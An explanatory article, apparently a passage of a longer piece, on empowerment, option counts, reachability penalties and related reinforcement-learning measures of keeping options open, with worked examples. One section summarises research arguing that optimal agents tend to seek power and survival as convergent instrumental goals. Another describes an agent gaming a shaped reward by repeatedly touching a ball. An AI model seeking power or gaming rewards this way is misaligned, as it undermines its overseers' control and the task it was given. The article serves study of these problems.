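# Empowerment, Option Counts and the General Usefulness of Keeping Options Open

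## What does it mean for a state to be useful for almost any goal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Some of the situations it can be in, called states, are useful for many different goals. Similarly, a traveller at a railway junction can reach more towns than one at the end of a branch line, and is usually better placed whichever town turns out to matter. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this usefulness. Empowerment, which comes from information theory, measures how much an agent's behaviour can influence its future. Simpler measures count the states the agent can reach. POWER averages how well the agent could do across a range of goals. Some researchers use these numbers only to describe states, while others reward an agent for making them large.

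Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Geometry of Empowerment* where an agent should go if it knows that someone will soon set it a task, but not which task.

### States, actions and reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses a small worked example, a column of five cells, that can illustrate most of the basic terms. The *state* is the cell the agent is in. The agent has two *actions*, up and down, and each produces a *transition* to another state. For example, going down from the third cell leads to the fourth. The two end cells are absorbing, meaning that an agent that enters one never leaves. *Reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, here 1 for entering the bottom cell and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "always go down" or "toss a coin".

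In the column, every action has only one possible result. In many problems an action can have several, so a transition is a set of probabilities over next states (a robot that tries to roll forward may skid left one time in ten). Researchers call a problem built from these parts a Markov decision process, or MDP, provided that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

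Most agents have to care about more than the next reward. The usual way to add up a stream of future rewards is to shrink each one by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent cares only about its immediate reward. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that everything ends at the next step. The value of an option depends heavily on $\gamma$. An option that takes forty steps to use is worth almost nothing to an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$, because $0.9^{40}$ is about 0.015.

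### Value and the critic

The value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onward, which depends on how the agent acts. *On-policy value* assumes the agent keeps following its current policy, while *optimal value* assumes it acts as well as possible for the given reward.

A state's optimal value and its on-policy value can differ widely. In Murphy's column with $\gamma = 0.9$, the three middle cells have optimal values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from top to bottom, because the best policy walks straight down. With the same cells and reward, the on-policy values for an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step are about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67.

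Optimal value obeys a rule known as Bellman's equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^*(s') \right]$$

The optimal value of a state is the highest total that any available action $a$ gives, where the total is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state $s'$ that it leads to (averaged, if chance plays a part). Because this is a maximum over actions, an extra action can raise the optimal value of a state but can never lower it. On-policy value instead averages over what the agent really does, so an option that the agent never takes adds nothing.

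Agents rarely know these numbers in advance, so many of them learn estimates. The *critic* is the learned part of an agent that predicts future reward from a state. In a common design, which the review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes, an "actor" selects the actions while the critic estimates how good they are, and the critic's prediction errors serve to improve the actor. The simplest learning rule for a critic is

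$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. Suppose the critic currently rates the cell just above the goal at 0.5, and the agent steps down from it and receives 1. The episode is over, so there is no later value to add. The error is 0.5, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 0.55. The next time the agent steps into that cell from the one above, the upper cell's estimate moves toward $0.9 \times 0.55$. In this way knowledge of the reward spreads backward, a cell at a time. The rule contains a reward and two estimates, and no term for how many exits a state has.

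The value a critic converges to depends on the training method. In standard actor-critic training, the critic learns from the actor's own behaviour, so it approaches on-policy value. Q-learning, another widely used method, takes a max over actions in its update, so its target is optimal value.

### Means and ends

Philosophers distinguish what is good for its own sake from what is good for the sake of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is "it just is", and whatever is good in this way has *intrinsic* value. Everything earlier in the chain has *extrinsic* value, which derives from what comes later.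 *Instrumental* value, the value of a means to an end, is the familiar kind of extrinsic value.

For a reinforcement-learning agent the string of questions stops at the reward. The middle cell of Murphy's column pays nothing, and it has value only because the bottom cell is two steps away. (The parallel is a loose one. A reward function is whatever the designer wrote down, and it involves no claim about what is really good.)

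The field also has a technical term, *intrinsic reward*, that sounds like the philosophers' term but means something else. It is a reward computed from the agent's own situation or experience rather than from success at a task. Murphy's example is a bonus for actions that the agent has seldom tried in a given state. Designers normally add such a bonus as a means, since an agent that explores should later do better at its task. But the learning algorithm treats the bonus like any other reward, and trains the agent to seek it whether or not it improves performance on the task.

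An extra reward for reaching useful states can distract an agent from its original task. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent with an extra reward for touching the ball. Touching the ball helps it win, but the agent might learn to touch the ball, back off and touch it again instead of trying to win. A known fix is to give every state a score $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. The agent then loses on leaving a high-scoring state what it gained on entering, up to the discount, and the best policy for the original task stays the best. A flat reward for every step spent in a good position doesn't guarantee this.

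Some means serve many ends, while others, like the key to a particular safe, serve only one. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and *convergently instrumental* when it helps with a range of objectives. Money is the paper's standard example. Physical restraint has the opposite effect, making most goals harder to pursue. The paper also gives the example of Atari video games, where staying alive helps both an agent that wants to finish the game and one that seeks only novelty. The idea draws on a 2012 thesis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) applies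 a similar idea to people, treating human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals.

*Generalized instrumental value* is the usefulness of a state across many possible goals. To measure it, someone has to decide which goals to include and how much weight to give each one, and the result can depend on that decision. For example, a locked door makes little difference to a prisoner who only wants to sleep. The result also depends on how competent the agent is assumed to be. POWER is based on optimal value, so it counts everything that a perfect agent could do from a given state.

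### Entropy and mutual information

Empowerment is defined without reference to goals, using the link between what an agent does and what happens afterwards. It uses two quantities from information theory, both of which can be explained with a box that has two buttons and two lamps.

Someone presses the left or the right button, and then either the red lamp or the green lamp lights up. *Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

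$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the person tosses a fair coin to decide which button to press, the entropy of the choice is 1 bit, the same as for a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If they press left nine times in ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. If they always press left, the choice is certain and the entropy is 0.

*Mutual information* measures how much of the uncertainty about one thing disappears, on average, when one learns another. For the button $X$ and the lamp $Y$,

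$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains once one knows which button the person pressed. Go back to the fair coin and suppose that the left button always lights red and the right always lights green. Before the press the lamp is uncertain by 1 bit and afterwards by none, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now suppose the wiring is broken and the lamp lights at random, whichever button the person presses. The lamp is exactly as varied as before, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the button has no bearing on it and the mutual information is 0. With a partly faulty box, in which the lamp matches the button three times out of four, it comes to about 0.19 bits. That is perhaps lower than one would guess for a box that works most of the time.

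So a future can be unpredictable without being under one's control. Mutual information also depends on the person's habits as well as the wiring. A person who always presses left gets a mutual information of 0 even from a perfect box, because the lamp never changes. Empowerment removes the dependence on habits by taking the highest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce.

### Three halls

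We can compute the measures side by side in an invented environment with three halls, each opening onto its own rooms.

| Hall | Rooms beyond it | How the agent gets into a room |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | It enters whichever it chooses |
| B | 4 | It enters whichever it chooses |
| C | 8 | The hall sends it to one at random, with equal chances, whatever it does |

No two halls share a room, so there are fourteen rooms. Leaving a hall takes one step. Rooms are absorbing, meaning that the agent never leaves a room once it enters. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each room, and the agent collects its room's reward at every step it spends there. The agent knows the layout from the start but learns the goal only once it is in a hall, when it can no longer switch to another hall.

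Which hall is the best one to be in before the goal is known?

No hall is best for every goal. If the only reward is in one of hall A's two rooms, hall A is the better place to be, even though hall B has more rooms. "Useful for almost any goal" therefore has to be a claim about a distribution of goals. If that distribution favors no room over another, it is hard to see a case for hall A, since the agent can pick the best of four rooms in hall B but only the better of two in hall A.

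Hall C is a hard case because more rooms lie beyond it than beyond the other two halls combined, but the agent can't choose which one it enters. The agent is like the person with the broken box, whose buttons don't affect the lamp. Hall C is still valuable to an agent whose goal gives high reward in all eight of those rooms and nowhere else. A measure of useful options therefore has to specify how to count futures that are possible but outside the agent's control, and existing measures do this differently.

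### Two questions about agents

Researchers have long conjectured that agents rewarded for having options behave like agents that value options as means to many goals, at least closely enough to be useful. Ji and colleagues quote this conjecture from Christoph Salge and co-authors, who named it the AI Empowerment Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, empowerment provides a motivation that isn't specific to any task but still produces behaviour that helps with a range of tasks.

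One reason for doubt comes from an example that Ji and colleagues use for a different purpose, to separate "being in control" from "actively exerting control". A hiker can climb to a mountain peak and stay there, or follow one of the many trails that lead down from it. A hiker who values the peak as a means climbs it for the trails, and sets off down one when she has a destination. A hiker rewarded only for standing where many trails begin would look the same on the way up, but for her, walking down a trail is a loss.

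The other question is whether a critic trained on one task's reward comes to track options even when the agent isn't rewarded for them. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which Turner and co-authors speculated that states' optimal values correlate strongly across reward functions. If that holds widely, a critic that is accurate about one task would carry a good deal of information about many others. But the three halls show how this could fail. If the only task gives reward in just one of hall A's rooms, and the actor has learned to go there, an accurate critic will rank hall A above hall B, however many doors hall B has.

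## How does empowerment measure control, and how is it computed?

In the board game Othello, a player with more legal moves usually has the stronger position. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) extended this idea from counting moves to measuring influence, which it called *empowerment*. The researchers wanted a utility function that a designer wouldn't have to rewrite for every new task, and they hypothesized that something like it might help living organisms survive.

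Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel. The agent puts information in by acting and gets information out by sensing what happened. If a hundred different actions all produce the same perceived result, no information gets through and the agent has no control. If the agent can reliably force the world into either of two states that it can tell apart, one bit gets through.

### The formula

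The *n-step empowerment* of a state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\ S_n \mid s)$$

Here $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the agent's next $n$ actions, and $S_n$ is its sensor reading after the last one (in the simplest case, the whole state). $I$ is mutual information, as in the example of the buttons and lamps. The agent picks a complete action sequence at random from a probability distribution $p$, and the maximum is taken over all such distributions. The world's transition probabilities stay fixed.

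Information theorists call this maximum the *capacity* of the channel. Unlike mutual information, it doesn't depend on how often the sender uses each signal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. They replace the controller with a source of randomness unconnected to anything else in the world. Any correlation between that randomness and the later sensor reading must then come from the agent's actions, so capacity measures causal influence.

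In hall A, each of the two doors leads to its own room. If the agent picks each door with equal probability, knowing its choice removes the 1 bit of uncertainty about the room, so the mutual information between choice and room is 1 bit. No other probabilities give more, so hall A's empowerment is 1 bit. Hall B's four doors give 2 bits in the same way. In hall C, the room is uncertain by 3 bits whether or not one knows the agent's choice, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Each of the fourteen rooms also has an empowerment of 0, because an agent in a room cannot affect where it will be next.

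The maximizing probabilities are used to calculate empowerment, not to choose actions. In hall B they give four options equal probability, but an agent that seeks empowerment need not pick among them at random. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the agent only works out how it *could* affect the world, and that the maximizing distribution differs from the one that governs its behaviour. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, point out that empowerment is a single number for a state. A separate method has to turn that number into actions. The simplest is to predict the state that each action leads to and pick the action whose resulting state has the highest empowerment. Another is to use the number as a reward for an ordinary learning algorithm. If a lobby opened onto all three halls, an agent using the first method would compare 1, 2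 and 0 bits and walk into hall B.

### Worlds without chance

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. Salge and colleagues prove this as follows. Each action sequence has one outcome, so knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, and the mutual information equals the outcome's entropy. With $N$ reachable states, that entropy is at most $\log_2 N$, and it reaches this maximum when all the states are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability.

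Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment for an agent that can move in four directions or stay put on an endless square grid. The agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, for one step and $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits, for two.

The mutual information is lower if the agent chooses all sequences with equal probability. The agent has 25 two-step sequences for those 13 cells, and five of them end where it started (stay twice, or go out and come back in one of four directions). It would therefore be back at the start a fifth of the time, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that the maximizing distribution corrects for this by dividing each sequence's weight by the number of sequences that end in the same place,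 so that every reachable cell becomes equally likely.

The gap between capacity and the mutual information under uniform choice is small on the grid, but it can be very large elsewhere. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Under uniform choice the outcome is almost always the first state, so the mutual information is little more than 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Capacity is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, because the maximizing distribution puts half the probability on the hundredth action and so fully counts the agent's choice between the two states.

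The problem gets worse as plans get longer. Jung and colleagues also work through a small noisy world with three states, one of them absorbing. In another state, the agent has two actions with distinct results, so it starts with two effective choices. But most longer action sequences end in the absorbing state, and they outweigh the rest when all sequences are equally likely. Under uniform choice, the effective number of choices therefore falls from 2 at one step to 1.45 at three and 1.14 at five, while the capacity-based number stays at 2.

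### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When outcomes are partly random, counting them is not enough, and we have to search for the best probabilities of choosing each action. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which two information theorists published separately in 1972. We can run it on a damaged version of the lamp box in which the left button always lights red. The right button has a loose wire and lights green half the time and red the other half.

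The algorithm starts by giving every action the same probability. Then, for each action $a$, it computes

$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}$$

where $p(s')$ is the overall probability of outcome $s'$ under the current action probabilities. An action gets a high $d$ if it tends to produce outcomes that are otherwise rare. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and repeats. The average of $d$ over the actions is the mutual information so far, and the algorithm stops when that average barely changes.

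| Round | Probability of pressing right | $d$(left) | $d$(right) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The left button starts with the higher $d$ because it is reliable, so the algorithm shifts probability toward it. That makes green rarer, which raises the right button's $d$, and the process settles where the two values are equal. The empowerment of this box is 0.322 bits.

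The calculation is quick for a box this small, but larger problems are difficult because the algorithm treats every complete action sequence as a separate action. With five moves and five steps there are 3,125 sequences, and with twenty steps there are about 95 trillion. Mohamed and Rezende give the algorithm's computational complexity as $O(N^K S^2)$, for $N$ actions, $K$ steps and $S$ states. If the agent sees the world as black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels, $S$ is $2^{400}$. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, which an agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't know.

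Jung and colleagues extended the algorithm to continuous states by replacing sums over states with random samples, and they had the agent learn a model of its world. But they kept to horizons of three or five steps, and the amount of computation still grows with the square of the number of sequences. Karl and colleagues dropped the algorithm and assumed that outcomes follow bell curves, for which much of the calculation has an exact formula. When they tested this on a simulated pendulum, empowerment was highest with the pendulum upright and still.

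### Guessing the behaviour from its outcome

The method that opened empowerment to neural networks starts by turning mutual information around. What the action reveals about the outcome is equal to what the outcome reveals about the action. So one can look at where the agent ended up and ask how well someone could guess what it did. In practice the guesser is a trained network, the *decoder*, which assigns a probability $q(a \mid s')$ to each action sequence $a$ given the final state $s'$. For any decoder at all,

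$$I(A;S') \ \ge\ H(A) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A \mid S')\right]$$

The first term on the right rewards variety in behaviour, and the second penalizes the decoder's bad guesses. The two sides are equal only if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Researchers call the right-hand side a *variational lower bound* and raise it by improving the decoder and the behaviour together.

If the agent in hall B chooses its four doors equally often, $H(A)$ is 2 bits. A perfect decoder identifies the door from the room with certainty, so the bound is also 2 bits. A decoder that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right door gives about 1.5 bits, and an untrained decoder that assigns 0.25 to every door gives 0. In hall C, even the best decoder can only assign equal probabilities to the doors, so the bound is 0 however long the decoder trains. A low score from this method may therefore mean that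 the agent has little control, or only that the decoder hasn't learned yet.

Mohamed and Rezende compared their empowerment estimates with exact values from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in mazes of at most 400 locations, at a horizon of five steps. Their networks took only pixels as input. In a two-room maze, the estimated and exact values had a correlation of 1.00 and an $R^2$ of 0.90, which suggests that the estimates ranked locations almost perfectly but were somewhat wrong about the amount of empowerment. Estimated and exact empowerment also peaked in the same places, at the center of a large room and near the doors in the two-room maze. In worlds with movable objects, where the method is most needed, they could not compute exact values.

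Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced action sequences with behaviours that respond to the current state. Their agent receives a code $z$ at the start of an episode and follows a policy that depends on the code and the state. They call each such behaviour an option, though later papers mostly call it a *skill*. The decoder guesses the code from the final state, and the agent's reward is $\log q(z \mid s') - \log p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is how often the code comes up. With 30 equally common skills, a confident correct guess earns nearly $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits. The agent can earn that regularly only if different skills lead to different final states.

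One of their experiments closely resembles hall C. The agent saw a pair of handwritten digits and could step either digit up or down, but the environment then selected a random image of the resulting digit. With 60,000 images for each position, there were 3.6 billion possible pairs, but the agent could control only which of the 100 digit combinations appeared. The estimate was 4.6 nats, or about 99.5 distinguishable outcomes, so it excluded nearly all the variety that the agent didn't control.

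The first version of the algorithm was hard to train. It worked with simple linear functions but failed with neural networks until Gregor and colleagues froze the reward while the policy learned and froze the policy while the reward learned. It also discouraged exploration. When an agent reaches a new place, its decoder hasn't been trained on that place, so the guess is poor, the reward is low, and the agent learns to stay away. Gregor and colleagues wrote a second algorithm to deal with these problems, and it produced the digit result.

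Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, trace much of the later disappointment with such methods to a related fault in the decoder, which learns to recognize the agent's current skills. When the agent considers a very different set of skills, the old decoder identifies them poorly and so underestimates how varied they are. Levy and colleagues gave the decoder the parameters of whatever policy it was evaluating, which tightens the bound. Their agents learned significantly more skills than the leading alternatives, although some researchers had concluded that empowerment itself cannot produce large sets of skills in continuous worlds.

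### Fixed plans and plans that react

The original definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent chooses its whole action sequence in advance and carries it out without observing the state along the way. A skill is *closed-loop*, because the agent observes the state before each action. The distinction makes no difference in a deterministic world, where the agent can predict every state it would observe. Salge and colleagues expected little difference in most noisy worlds either.

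Gregor and colleagues found a large difference between the two kinds of agent when they tested them on grids where a random push followed every step. The table gives their estimates as effective numbers of reachable states.

| Grid | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, size 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, size 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, size 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, size 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

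These are results from trained agents rather than exact capacities, so part of the gap could come from how well each agent trained. But the choice can also change which state scores highest. Gregor and colleagues built a grid world with an open square and a narrow corridor. The square is a checkerboard of two kinds of cell. Only left and right moves are safe on one kind, and only up and down moves are safe on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap that it rarely escapes. Moves also sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't observe its surroundings as it moves soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on.

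For this world they computed open-loop empowerment exactly, at horizons of one to six steps. It was low in the square and fell as the horizon grew, so an agent maximizing it would stay in the corridor. An agent that can look before each step crosses the square safely, and its empowerment there grows quadratically with the number of steps. They compare the open-loop calculation to driving through a city by following a sequence of turns fixed in advance.

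### What an agent could do and what it can do now

*Potential empowerment* is the maximum in the definition, and *effective empowerment* is the information that one particular set of behaviours carries about the future. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) defines both in terms of $K$ equally likely skills. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the skill and the future state under the agent's current policy, and potential empowerment is the highest value of that mutual information under any policy.

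Suppose an agent in hall B has four skills. If all four go through the same door, its effective empowerment is 0. If two use one door and two use another, it is 1 bit, and if each has its own door, it is 2 bits. The potential empowerment is 2 bits in all three cases. The number of skills also limits effective empowerment. An agent with two skills can't exceed 1 bit, and for such an agent halls A and B tie.

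The distinction resembles the one between optimal and on-policy value. Potential empowerment, like optimal value, credits a state with things the agent has never learned to do. Gregor and colleagues argue that a possibility is no use to an agent that cannot learn to realize it. They say the agent should head for states where it expects to have the most control *after* learning. These may differ from both the states where it has the most control now and the states where a perfect agent would have the most.

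### Sensors, horizon and noise

The designer's choices affect the empowerment score even though there is no reward function to adjust. For example, if the agent's sensors reported only that it was in a room, but not which room, all three halls would score 0.

Klyubin and colleagues (2005) showed this by putting a box on their grid and computing five-step empowerment. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells from anywhere, which gives a score of 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some paths, so nearby scores drop slightly, to as low as 5.86 bits, whether or not the agent can see the box. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, scores near the box rise to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. If the agent can push the box but not see it, its actions have the same effects on the world, but the score is 5.93 bits everywhere.

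Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows at the start. Suppose a switch, set at random, swaps the wiring of the lamp box. An agent that sees the switch has 1 bit of empowerment in either position, but one that can't see it has none, because the lamps light at random whichever button it presses. Salge and colleagues cite a general result that knowing more about the starting situation never lowers average empowerment. Researchers call the score *context-free* if it ignores the starting state and *context-dependent* if it takes it into account. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a 2025 primer, notes that an agent needs the context-dependent kind to decide how to act.

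Empowerment depends only on what lies within the horizon $n$, so something just beyond it has no effect on the score. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues (2005) found one-step scores between 1 and 2.32 bits, which depend only on the walls right next to the agent. Ten-step scores ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the top score means that the agent can reach 85 of the 100 cells. The ten-step scores tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze.

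A very long horizon can give every state the same empowerment. With 100 steps the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 100$. Very rich sensors have the same effect. If the agent could sense every action it had taken, each action sequence would count as a different outcome, and every state would again score the same. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings that know and can do everything see no structure in the world.

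Noise is essential when positions are continuous. Without it, any two actions count as having different outcomes, even if they leave a robot in almost the same place, so every state scores the maximum. Jung and colleagues therefore added a little random noise to deterministic simulations, which can be read as the limited precision of real sensors and motors. The amount of noise determines how far apart two futures must be to count as different, so a score in bits from a continuous world means little without the noise model.

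### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

The estimators above need either a model of the world or a chance to act in it. In October 2026 Garg and colleagues introduced the first estimator of potential empowerment that learns only from unlabelled recordings. These recordings contain states, actions and next states, but no rewards, and may come from any agent behaving in any way. They don't show which skill produced each outcome, which a decoder needs to know in order to learn.

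Garg and colleagues get round it with state occupancy, the discounted share of future time that a behaviour spends in each state. Write $M_z(s,a,x)$ for the share of time that skill $z$ will spend in state $x$ if the agent starts in $s$ with action $a$. Then

$$M_z(s,a,x) = (1-\gamma)\,[x = s] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[M_z(s',a',x)\right]$$

where $[x = s]$ is 1 if the agent is in $x$ now and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action that skill $z$ takes there. The rule has the same form as a critic's target, with a payment for the present plus a discounted estimate from the next state. A network can therefore learn it one recorded step at a time, even if no recorded agent ever followed skill $z$.

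The system trains networks to predict the occupancy of each of 50 skills. At the same time, it trains the policy behind the skills to shift its actions so that each skill's predicted future becomes easier to tell from the others'. A penalty keeps the policy near the recorded actions, because the data contain no information about untried actions. After a million training steps, the effective empowerment of the trained skills serves as the estimate of potential empowerment.

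The resulting maps look sensible. In a maze with a simulated four-legged "ant", empowerment peaks at the two corridor junctions and falls off in dead ends. On a soccer field, it peaks around the ball. In a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, it collapses at the entrances, which work like small versions of hall C. A robot arm's empowerment rises as it grasps a block and falls while it carries the block through the air, because it must keep its gripper closed to stay in control.

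The evidence for these maps is weaker than Mohamed and Rezende's. Nobody can compute the true values in such environments, so Garg and colleagues judged the maps by whether they matched expectations. They also adapted four earlier estimators to recorded data, and none produced a comparable map. One captured the broad pattern but was very noisy, another gave its maximum value almost everywhere, and a third gave practically unbounded values.

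Garg and colleagues report that the penalty for straying from the data has to lie within a range of about a factor of ten. On one soccer dataset made of short clips, most of the recorded behaviour near the ball was dribbling. When they raised the penalty tenfold, every learned skill dribbled there, and the map showed a dip in empowerment exactly at the ball. The agent's options were unchanged, but the estimator could no longer find skills that used them. The amount of noise in the actions mattered much less, and varying it a thousandfold hardly changed the average estimate in the ant maze. This is surprising given the role of noise in continuous worlds, and may be because the networks already represent each future as a distribution of fixed width.

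Garg and colleagues then used the frozen estimates as a bonus for agents learning to reach goals, which were otherwise rewarded only on arrival. They tested nine datasets across four tasks, with five training runs for each combination. Adding the bonus improved the agent's results in five of the nine cases and made little difference in the other four. They tried three bonus sizes in each case and reported the best, which gives the bonus some advantage because the plain agent had no such setting to tune.

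## How do counting reachable states and rewarding new ones differ from empowerment?

In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach, so a designer might count those states directly instead of using information theory. The *option count* of a state is the number of distinct states the agent can reach from it, within a horizon if the designer sets one. Another way to encourage variety is a *coverage bonus*, a reward for visiting states that the agent has seldom or never visited. A state's option count stays the same however often the agent returns to it, whereas a coverage bonus depends on where the agent has already been and, in most versions, shrinks with repeated visits.

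### Reaching a state by choice or by luck

If we count only rooms, hall A has an option count of 2, hall B of 4 and hall C of 8. Their empowerments are 1, 2 and 0 bits. Both measures rank hall B above hall A, but hall C ranks first by option count and last by empowerment, because a plain count includes every state that might come next, whether or not the agent can influence which one does.

One remedy is to weight each state by the agent's best chance of getting there. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

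$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state that the agent can be sure of reaching in ten steps has a reachability of 0.35. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance doesn't matter, and $R$ is the highest probability with which the agent can ever arrive.

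When $\gamma_r = 1$, the reachabilities of the rooms sum to 2 in hall A. In hall B the agent can reach any room with certainty, so each room contributes 1 and the sum is 4. In hall C no policy can reach a particular room with probability above 1/8, so the eight rooms sum to only 1. The base-2 logarithms of these sums are 1, 2 and 0, which are exactly the halls' empowerments.

That agreement comes from the halls' tidy probabilities. In the damaged lamp box, the best chance of red is 1 (from the left button) and the best chance of green is 1/2 (from the right). These add up to 1.5, whose logarithm is 0.58 bits, while the box's empowerment is 0.32 bits. The reachability total is higher because it takes the best action for each lamp separately, whereas empowerment is reduced by the fact that either button could have produced a red lamp.

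Discounting also helps when the horizon is so long that every cell of the 100-cell maze has the same option count. If $\gamma_r$ is below 1, cells near the middle have higher totals because the other cells are closer.

### Penalizing lost options

Krakovna and colleagues used reachability as the basis for a penalty. They wanted an agent to finish its task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest route. Their *relative reachability* measure compares the agent's current state $s$ with a baseline state $b$:

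$$d(s;b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x} \max\big(R(b;x) - R(s;x),\ 0\big)$$

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all $|S|$ states. The three halls and fourteen rooms make 17 states. If the baseline is hall B and the agent has stepped into one of its rooms, it can no longer reach the hall or the other three rooms, so the penalty is 4/17, or 0.24. The same step from hall A has a penalty of 2/17, or 0.12. From hall C the penalty is slightly lower, 0.11, because the agent loses the hall and only a one-in-eight chance of reaching each of the other seven rooms.

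A cruder penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline would be 1 in all three cases. Krakovna and colleagues object that such a penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. They tested the penalty in a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. Both moves make the exact starting position unreachable, so the crude penalty gives the agent no reason to take the longer path, and it failed with every baseline they tried. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because that makes every arrangement with the box elsewhere unreachable.

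The choice of baseline also affects what the agent does. In another test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a lost option, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last step.

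Because of the $\max(\cdot, 0)$ in the formula, the agent gets no reward for gaining new options. The penalty therefore gives it a reason to keep the options it has but not to look for more, whereas a reward for empowerment gives it a reason to do both.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists arrived at option counts from a different direction, by asking how much freedom of choice a set of options gives a person. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave only one way to rank such sets, which is by size. The survey *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) writes the axioms out, for a ranking that is also transitive:

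1. Any two sets that contain a single option offer equal freedom.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they compare. (This is the *independence* axiom.)

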